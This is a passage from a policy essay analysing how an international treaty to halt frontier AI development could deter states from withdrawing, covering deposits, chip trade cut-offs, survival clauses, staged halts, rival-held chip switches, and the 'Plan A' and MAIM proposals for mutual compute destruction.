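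Some evidence suggests that deposits help. In experiments, Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits could increase contributions even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable. Paying a deposit seems to reassure the other players. For climate change, Gersbach and Winkler (2021) calculate that a fund that repays countries for cutting emissions could keep every country in an agreement for less than 0.5 per cent of world GDP (roughly $600 billion today).

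### How big would the deposit have to be?

An AI halt would need a much larger deposit, because a state that leaves avoids its share of the burden and also gains a chance at the prize for winning the AI race. The table assumes that 100 points in the payoff model stand for $10 trillion, about a third of annual US output. It shows the deposit needed to keep a leading state in the treaty if that state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race.

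| Prize for winning and risk of disaster | If the rival stays in the halt | If the rival is certain to race |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion, 2% risk | $3.4 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion, 10% risk (after activation) | $4.9 trillion | $28 trillion |

China's foreign exchange reserves, the largest in the world, are between $3 trillion and $4 trillion. The figures in the last column are so large because a state that keeps to the halt while its rival races to develop AI expects to lose. Few people would want to force a state to do that, so the treaty should refund the deposit if a rival resumes development. But then a state that wanted to leave could get its money back by accusing its rival, and somebody would have to judge whether the accusation was true.

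Even $4.9 trillion may be too little. If the winner of the race could take its money back, a state would lose its deposit only if it lost the race or everyone lost, which has a 37 per cent chance in this example. The deposit would then have to exceed $13 trillion. Perhaps no sum would deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance over every other country, since it expects to control the economy that gives the money its value.

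States would also have to pay their deposits when they signed, before anyone knew how much a state could gain by reneging. That would become clear only at activation, when a state could refuse to top up its deposit. For goals too expensive to secure with one deposit, Gerber and Wichardt suggest working in small steps and returning the deposits after each. This suits emissions cuts, because a country gains only a little by cheating for one year, but it doesn't suit a halt, where a few weeks of forbidden training might secure the whole gain.

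Somebody also has to hold the money. Gerber and Wichardt mention the World Bank and point out that the holder only has to refuse repayment, which is easier than collecting a fine. But the World Bank is based in Washington and the United States is its largest shareholder, so China would hardly trust it with trillions. Central banks in several neutral countries might be more acceptable. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, which showed that foreign institutions can withhold a nuclear power's money, though Russia went on fighting. The United States would also have to pay in gold or foreign currency, because dollars and Treasury bonds are promises that it could later refuse to honour.

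A deposit could still help retain a country that has little chance of winning a race, since that country would gain much less by leaving.

### Cutting off trade with states outside

The best-known treaty with a trade penalty for staying out is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were obeying the limits were exempt. Every UN member state has since joined, and none has left.

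In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the economist Scott Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Paris Agreement. Paris relies on naming and shaming, which did little to avert a catastrophe in a game that tested it. Barrett says that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". A trade rule provides some assurance, because a country outside the treaty loses markets, and loses more as membership grows. But it is hard to tell how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from its trade rules. Members also helped developing countries pay for compliance, and industry found affordable substitutes for the chemicals. An AI developer that has to stop training has no substitute for the forbidden model.

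Article VI of the MIRI draft applies a similar rule to AI hardware. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, with inspectors tracking each sale, but sales to non-members would face a "presumption of denial". The rule for chipmaking equipment is stricter, since even a sale between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider how likely the buyer was to leave. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The Council could also cap yearly chip production so that no member accumulated enough for a quick breakout.

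As a non-member, a state that left would lose its supply of new chips, even if it ignored the draft's rule on surrendering its old ones and kept them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, and possibly stopping non-members from renting members' chips over the internet.

### Who could be cut off?

Chip production is still concentrated enough to make this threat serious. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

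China is short of AI chips, so Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market does not make the country self-sufficient. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of that market would fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent in 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about 50 per cent. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, using very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can produce, also estimates 4 per cent for 2026, and 2 per cent for 2027. Nvidia's chips also still lead in frontier training, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but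 Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

So a trade cut-off could keep China well behind for years, but it would do little in the first weeks after China left the treaty. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. That share surely includes more than 100,000 H100s, and 100,000 could pass MIRI's training limit in about seven hours. Even if a quarter of China's chips wore out every year and China could replace none of them, it would still have 97 per cent of them after six weeks.

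The United States also denies China many of the best chips and chipmaking machines already, so members have less left to cut off. They could strengthen the threat of a cut-off by first selling China hardware it can't buy now, but that would shorten China's breakout time if it left anyway.

| Departing state | What it would lose | How strongly the threat binds it |
|---|---|---|
| A country that imports all its AI chips, such as India | All new AI chips | Strongly, but over several years |
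| Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands | Foreign parts and most of its customers | Strongly, though it could hold back its own part of the supply chain |
| China | The foreign chips and machines it can still buy | Partly |
| United States | Taiwanese processors, Dutch machines and Korean memory | Weakly, because its suppliers rely on American customers and, in some cases, American protection |

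The threat of a trade cut-off is weakest against the United States, the state whose withdrawal would matter most. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the country could probably keep developing AI for a long time with the chips it already has.

### Duties that last after a state has left

Survival clauses like the one Goldschmidt proposed for nuclear exports are common in investment treaties. These treaties typically let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration, for example if it seizes their factory. If a government ends the treaty on its own, investments made before then usually stay protected for another 5 to 20 years.

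The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing energy investments in a country for 20 years after that country leaves. Italy left at the start of 2016, and the next year a British oil company used the treaty to challenge an Italian ban on drilling near the coast. Arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million in 2022, but a second panel annulled the award in 2025.

These clauses haven't stopped governments from leaving. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) counts 176 unilateral terminations of two-country investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, 75 of them by India. *Strategized Exit* (Wu, 2024) examined 473 such treaties, 160 of which had been ended by one party, and found that a longer survival clause made unilateral termination more likely.

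Wu explains this as a bargaining tactic. After termination, existing investors stay protected but new ones don't, which gives the other government a reason to negotiate a replacement, especially if the gap could last a long time. For instance, Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, triggering a ten-year survival clause, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018.

A simpler explanation may be that negotiators write long clauses when they expect trouble. Huikuri and Shim studied more than 2,500 treaties and found that capital-exporting democracies tend to demand longer commitments from less democratic partners. Long clauses might therefore be a sign of a shaky relationship rather than a cause of exit. Wu's main statistical tests also rest on only about 200 observations. But neither explanation gives much reason to think a longer clause deters a government from leaving.

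In an AI halt, inspection would probably be the most useful duty to preserve after a state withdraws. Extending the training ban for two years after withdrawal would amount to a longer notice period, and a state determined to train would break it anyway. Inspection could help with states that leave for other reasons. A government that had quarrelled with the others over money, for example, might let inspectors stay to prove that it wasn't training. If it shut them out, the others would have an early warning.

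A survival clause could also discourage a state from leaving just before the trigger is met. Under such a clause, the halt would still bind a state if the trigger were met within, for example, two years of its exit. Enforcement would be harder than under investment treaties, where companies bring the claims and can ask courts in many countries to seize a government's assets. One remedy would be to keep the state's deposit until the two years end.

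None of this helps if the main parties want to leave together. In *Breaking Free*, Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues (2024) advise that governments ending an investment treaty should ideally agree to neutralise its survival clause. The United States and China could do the same if both decided to race.

### Could a temporary exemption prevent a permanent exit?

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that trade agreements last longer if governments can temporarily suspend their commitments in return for accepting a penalty. A government signing a trade deal can't foresee which of its industries will later demand protection. If it has no legal way to give in, strong enough pressure may make it abandon the whole deal. An escape clause lets it raise a tariff for a while, accept a penalty such as compensating its partners, and then return to the rules.

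The price of an exemption has to be high enough that governments don't use one whenever it is convenient, but lower than what they would lose by leaving the treaty. Let g be a government's gain from breaking the rule, k the price of an exemption and v the value of remaining a member. The government prefers an exemption to obeying if g is greater than k, and to leaving if k is less than v. Suppose v = 19 and k = 5. A government that would gain 3 obeys the rule. One that would gain 8 pays for an exemption and ends up 3 ahead, whereas leaving would put it 11 behind.

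In March 2002, for example, President Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel under the World Trade Organization's rules on temporary protection. He removed them 21 months later, after the organisation had ruled them unlawful and the European Union had threatened to retaliate. The United States remained a member throughout.

This reasoning fails if a single exempted training run could be decisive. A government can remove a tariff, but it can't reliably undo the training of a model, because somebody may have kept a copy. If the model gave the state a lasting advantage, the value it places on membership, v, might fall to almost nothing, and it would then have no reason to come back. If each exempted run had a 10 per cent chance of producing such a model, five runs would have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one.

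An exemption would also permit what the safety institute had just found too dangerous. Exemptions make more sense for activities that a state can later stop, such as running an existing model at a much larger scale during a pandemic. Small training runs to test a safety method might also qualify, if they were jointly supervised and every party received the results.

### Staged halts, review dates and shared benefits

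States could phase in a halt. A first warning might require developers to report large training runs, a second might cap the size of those runs, and only a third would stop them. Each step would demand less than a sudden halt, and states could learn from the early steps whether their partners keep their word.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is sincere. It expects a sincere rival to comply with each stage 95 per cent of the time and an insincere one 50 per cent of the time. After one stage of compliance, its confidence should rise to 74 per cent, and after three stages to 91 per cent. However, a clever cheat would comply with all the easy stages and break only the last one, so the government would learn almost nothing from the easy stages.

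Scher and colleagues outline a staged path to the agreement they propose, as an example rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. They would adopt binding limits after testing ways to verify compliance. This would give the two governments some practice at cooperating before they had to give up anything valuable.

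A staged halt would also give states time to prepare. Scher and colleagues consider registering data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, but warn that this might give states more opportunity to hide chips. A staged halt would have the same problem. A fast-improving model might also pass from the first warning to the last within weeks.

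Fixed review dates could give an unhappy government a reason to wait instead of leaving. The MIRI draft provides for a conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues think AI may change too quickly for that. Under a conditional halt, the first review should probably come a few months after activation. The rule for handling disagreement at the review matters more than the date. If renewing the halt requires unanimous agreement, any party can end it by refusing. If ending the halt requires unanimous agreement, a government that wants to resume training may see no point in waiting for the review.

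Members could also share the benefits of AI systems that are safe to use. MIRI proposes giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, with help for poorer countries. A benefit that a state loses by leaving works much like a deposit, except that nobody has to hold the money. Like the deposit in the example above, it would need to be worth about $4.9 trillion to the leading state. But that state would be supplying much of the technology and would still have it after leaving, so shared access would work better on other countries than on the one most likely to win a race.

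## Could shared control over AI chips make leaving pointless?

Shared control over AI chips could take away most of what a state hopes to gain by leaving a halt, but only if its rival would use that control and accept heavy losses in doing so. Deposits and trade cut-offs make leaving more expensive, while the proposals in this section would let other states stop a departing state's chips from running, through shutdown switches, shared licences or data centres built within a rival's reach.

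### Chips that need a rival's permission

In the simplest version, American chips would run only while they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. A state that restarted forbidden training could soon lose the use of its data centres.

In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a more elaborate system, in which a security processor attached to each AI chip could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block computations that break agreed rules. The chips would accept new rules only if several states had signed them cryptographically, so no government could rewrite the rules alone. Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a valid set would lock.

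States could also require AI chips to have operating licences signed by one or more major powers. If any one signature is enough, nobody can switch off a country's chips over a political quarrel, but the United States could go on licensing its own chips after leaving the treaty. If every major power has to sign, any of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto regularly. They think it would mainly give countries that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

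The same veto lets one state extract concessions from the others by refusing to approve new rules when the old ones expire. One remedy is to let a majority extend the old rules. That wouldn't work if the United States and China were the only parties, because a majority would still require both to agree.

If a state can break out in six weeks, three-month permissions are far too long, and a halt would need permissions that lapse within days or hours. But with expiry times that short, a broken connection or a brief diplomatic row could shut down hospitals and banks that rely on AI.

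None of this technology is ready for two rivals to depend on. Commercial chips already contain security modules, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that governments would trust designs made for ordinary customers, and think states might have to develop a new module together. They expect industry could scale up a basic version fairly quickly, but that a high degree of assurance would take longer. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, estimated that the technology for verifying a deal was one to two years from ready. A switch held by a foreign government would probably take longer, because it requires more trust than a device that only reports. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The AI Futures Project estimates, according to 80,000 Hours, that verification hardware would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

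### Why leaving might gain a state very little

Aarne and Petrie's argument for stability depends on each side quickly detecting and matching a restart by the other. If each can see what the other's data centres are doing almost as it happens, a state that restarts forbidden training will be found out, and the other will restart as well. The first state gets hardly any head start, and both lose the safety that the halt gave them. A government that foresees this has little reason to go first.

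Their model gives a working agreement a value of 1, and gives a value of 0 both to a disaster and to losing the race. Let U be the value of winning, p the chance that a race ends in disaster, and f the chance that the first state to leave goes on to win. Staying is better if

U(1 − p)f < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that U is at most 1.5 and p is at least 10 per cent. Leaving would then make sense only if a state's chance of winning, f, were above 74 per cent. If the two sides are evenly matched and detection is fast, f should stay close to 50 per cent, so neither would leave.

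| Value of winning (U) | Risk of disaster (p) | A state stays if its chance of winning after leaving first (f) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If p is above 1 − 1/U, leaving is a mistake even for a state that is sure to win. With U at 1.5, that means a risk above one in three. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U, which is right only when U is 2.)

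The argument fails in the last row, where the prize is so large that even a state with a 50 per cent chance of winning would leave. Aarne and Petrie think 1.5 is reasonable, but they note that a government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U between 2 and 10. Their figure for p comes partly from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent, but the model depends on the risk that a president or a general believes in.

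Fast detection also does little to reduce an existing lead. A leader that started with an 80 per cent chance of winning would leave unless it put the risk above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other side could offer concessions to keep the leader in the agreement. If the leader put the risk at 10 per cent, the concessions would have to make the agreement 8 per cent more valuable to it. That seems achievable, but negotiators would have to bargain over quantities that nobody can measure.

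The most doubtful assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, since most states would rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74 per cent threshold falls to 61 per cent. If losing is worth 0.8, it falls to 44 per cent, and two evenly matched states would both want to leave.

Finally, the other side needs time to respond. Aarne and Petrie concede that monitoring alone would be unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage by briefly breaking the rules. If violations were detected almost immediately, the state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which they considered implausible in April 2025. But if compute keeps growing during a halt, the AI Futures Project's own rule of thumb implies that an intelligence explosion could take less than a day by 2040.

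Chips that block forbidden training would be safer than monitoring in that case, because a state couldn't restart at once. But if one state escaped the controls while its rival's chips were still locked, it could build a much bigger lead than under monitoring, where both sides are free to restart together. Aarne and Petrie therefore lean towards monitoring wherever it is good enough.

### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

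The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further than locking chips. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. Each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". This is meant to stop those data centres from fuelling a much faster race if the deal fails.

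Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told 80,000 Hours that he would combine two methods. New chips would need regular codes from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could send forces to seize the other's nearby sites, but the staff would presumably destroy the chips first to prevent their capture. Neither country would then have the new chips, so both would be back to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

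Kokotajlo would host the data centres abroad because missiles aimed at those in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. Seizing a site in Mongolia would be less provocative. Foreign hosting also reassures politicians who don't trust a technical switch, though others find the switch easier to accept.

The hosts would have their own demands. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography when they are sovereign states, and that vulnerability doesn't necessarily make anyone more stable. Kokotajlo replies that if these two refused, other countries could volunteer in return for money, a share of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. That seems plausible for a poor country with no AI industry. But a host could also seize the chips itself, as Kokotajlo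 acknowledges, so a third government would hold power over each superpower's economy. Mongolia is also landlocked between China and Russia, so American hardware would have to cross or fly over one of them, and its whole electricity system produces only a gigawatt or two, about enough for one or two frontier data centres.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not need the target's consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, define it as a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that the great powers already face this deterrent, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

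In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls compute destruction a version of MAIM, but the two differ in what a state agrees to and what it risks.

| Arrangement | How it stops a state that leaves | What the other side risks by using it | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival-held switches or shared licences | The chips lose their permission to run | Losing its own chips in return | Proposals and early components |
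| Data centres hosted abroad | Troops seize the site or the staff wreck the chips | Losing its own sites in return, and possibly war | A scenario, with nothing built |
| MAIM | Sabotage or attack, without the target's consent | Counter-sabotage, and possibly war with a nuclear power | Some means exist now |

MAIM doesn't require anyone to install anything or persuade a rival to become vulnerable, so it could back up a conditional halt from the first day. But a state can't be sure in advance that its sabotage will work, and the target hasn't agreed on when an attack would be justified. MIRI's Protective Actions would supply written rules for similar attacks, and mutual switches would replace the attack with a gentler measure. Aarne and Petrie call a mutual veto a less explosive variant of MAIM, "both literally and figuratively".

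### Could the other side find out and act in time?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, sees three problems with compute destruction. The other side might not detect a violation, might be unwilling to destroy the data centres, or might destroy them too slowly.

Davidson thinks several days could be too long to detect a violation, because an intelligence explosion might be over by then. Even if the explosion were only half finished, the violator could keep what it had learned and start the next stage of the race with a lead.

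Kokotajlo proposes that research data centres publish their activity continuously. Monthly inspections would leave gaps, and a few officials might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. If rival companies and foreign governments could read the same logs as the work happened, someone with a reason to object would probably notice quickly. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that states could declare. Continuous publication is a good way to catch open violations. It is weaker when experts disagree about what the logs show, since they could spend a week arguing before they confirmed a violation.

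The means of destruction would have to be just as fast. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from the data centres it owns abroad, so that it can't defend them. That might work for two powers, but a third complicates it. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near the United States and some near China, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe might decide to race together.

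### Would a government choose to retaliate?

Davidson worries most about the decision to retaliate. If the United States breaks the deal, China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. Retaliating would bring certain, immediate and painful losses for Chinese companies and citizens, while the losses from racing are uncertain and come later.

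The choice is different under nuclear deterrence, because a country with missiles on the way to its cities is about to lose most of what it wanted to protect, and holding back its own missiles saves little. Under compute destruction, the country deciding whether to retaliate still has its whole economy. Davidson adds that if mutual fear works here as it does with nuclear weapons, neither side is likely to destroy anything, which is good in the nuclear case but here means that nobody stops the violator.

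Retaliation might not restore China's position either. In Plan A's projection for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. Countries also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of each other's reach. These are split roughly as compute was before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent. If both sides destroyed everything they could reach, China would drop from more than half as much compute as the United States to about a tenth as much.

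The earlier payoff model, with its invented numbers, illustrates when retaliation would be worthwhile. Suppose China has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it joins the race. Destroying both sides' data centres would halve the risk of disaster but cut China's chance of winning to 10 per cent. As before, winning is worth 100 points, losing −50 and a disaster −1,000, with 100 points representing $10 trillion.

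| Risk of disaster if the race goes on | The most China would give up to stop it |
|---|---|
| 2% | Nothing |
| 5% | Nothing |
| 10% | About $2 trillion |
| 20% | About $7 trillion |
| 50% | About $23 trillion |

In the top two rows, China would be worse off after retaliating even if the data centres were worthless. Even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is an enormous danger, isn't enough to make retaliation worthwhile in this example. Retaliating makes China more likely to lose the race, so only the fear of a disaster can make its threat credible here.

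The losses could also extend far beyond the data centres. Davidson argues that the violator could soon rebuild unless the parties also destroyed its chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. In Plan A's heavily automated economy, that would mean destroying most physical industry. China's annual output today is roughly $20 trillion, so on these numbers only a government that put the risk near 50 per cent would accept a loss that large. Companies would also fight the destruction. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against American limits on its chip exports, which threatened it far less than destroying its industry would.

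Kokotajlo accepts that destroying compute would be a huge loss and says it should be, because otherwise governments would do it over a tariff dispute. He wants them to do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's intelligence explosion that would leave them powerless. If a violation didn't frighten them enough, they would use ordinary pressure such as trade restrictions instead. By his reasoning, if nobody punishes a violation, the other powers must consider it fairly safe, and that situation is still better than today's race.

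That reply holds only if governments judge the danger well, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern about the plan is bad judgement by regulators. Retaliation also depends on governments staying afraid for years, through changes of leader and public mood. A conditional halt has a small advantage here, because it would begin just after a safety institute had found the danger, when governments are most likely to be frightened.

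A threat can also deter without being certain. In the earlier example, the leading state expected to gain $4.9 trillion by leaving after activation. Suppose that it would get none of this if its rival retaliated, and would lose $20 trillion instead. It would stay if it thought the chance of retaliation was above about one in five:

4.9 / (4.9 + 20) ≈ 20 per cent

So Davidson may be right that governments would usually back down, and the threat could still work. But both sides fear the same destruction. Threatening greater destruction gives the violator more to fear, but also makes the other side less likely to carry out the threat.

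Davidson suggests fixing this by taking the decision away from people and letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm an irreversible economic disaster. Governments that signed a treaty because they feared losing control of AI also seem unlikely to give it that power.

A less damaging threat looks more promising. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating the chips used for AI research from those that serve customers, and applying the veto only to research. A state could then stop a rival's training without closing its banks, and would risk only its own research chips in return. But this requires customer-serving chips that nobody can use for large-scale research, which they expect to be very hard to build in early versions.

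### What if the states disagree, or want to use the switch for something else?

Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, which matters more because the only penalty it sets out is destruction. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that treaties usually narrow what governments can bargain over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, was meant to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. The essay compares Plan A's reliance on threats between presidents to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It suggests that the gap is probably not an oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither government would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

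The plan's authors think case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation, and they said they would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one that works. Their reply doesn't address the essay's narrower point that governments would hesitate to sign. Before letting a rival put its economy at risk, a government would want to know what happens in the weeks before anyone acts.

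Switches could fill part of this gap, because a chip that has lost its permission can presumably start again when the permission returns. A treaty could let a state that suspects a violation stop a small share of the other's research chips for a few days while a panel examined the evidence. The penalty would grow if the panel confirmed the violation, and the accuser would owe compensation if it didn't. Governments would be more willing to take this step than to resort to destruction, because it would do far less damage and they could reverse it. Data centres in Mongolia don't allow such a limited response, since troops can't seize a building partially.

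The essay also warns that a government might destroy compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage by destroying both countries' compute. China, in turn, might fear an unstable American president. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises a related risk for ordinary data centres, which may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

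Kokotajlo's reply about cost works well enough for tariff disputes but less well for a war, because a government already fighting over Taiwan would mind the economic damage less and might welcome the chance to hurt its enemy. Such a war is one of the cases in which Kokotajlo thinks the new data centres should be destroyed, so that neither side can race to develop AI during it. But that would give a country that expected a war a strong reason never to put its data centres within the enemy's reach.

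### Would states accept this before the halt begins?

A conditional halt appeals to governments mainly because it requires little of them at first, and shared control would remove that advantage. Once the switches worked, each country's AI industry would depend on a rival choosing not to use them, even if the danger threshold was never reached. As the essay on Plan A points out, a leader would be accepting a definite danger to reduce a vague one.

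In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and argued publicly the next month that no chip should contain a kill switch. A treaty would at least expose both sides to shutdowns, whereas the suspected features would have exposed only China. But the episode suggests that Beijing would agree to shared control only if it were very worried about AI or about losing the race.

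If governments waited until activation to introduce shared controls, they would be more frightened and so more willing to accept them, but most of the world's chips would not have them. Building new data centres abroad would take months at best, and surely longer in a country with little spare electricity. New chips would also replace old ones only gradually. Plan A assumes that the world's compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. At that rate, even if every chip made after activation had the controls, chips without them would still provide 20 per cent of the total after one year and 4 per cent after two. If the halt stopped chip production to avoid a compute overhang, that share would hardly fall.

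Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a major AI incident, governments would pause frontier research, install the new chips first in data centres that run approved models, and then let research resume on them step by step. A halt that followed this sequence would have to hold without shared control during its first year or two, when a state may have a nearly finished model that it could resume training.

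A compromise would be to install the controls early but leave them dormant. Every new chip would contain the security processor from the day the treaty took effect, and each government would license its own chips. At activation, the chips would start to need a foreign signature as well. The states would therefore have jointly reviewed the design and equipped the chips before the emergency. If each government had to switch over its own chips, a state that wanted to keep training could refuse. If the chips switched automatically when enough other states declared that the trigger had been met, that state would have been exposed to its rivals from the beginning. The first version is easier to sign, and it would still give the others a useful warning, because a government that hadn't switched its chips over within a few days of activation might be planning to restart.
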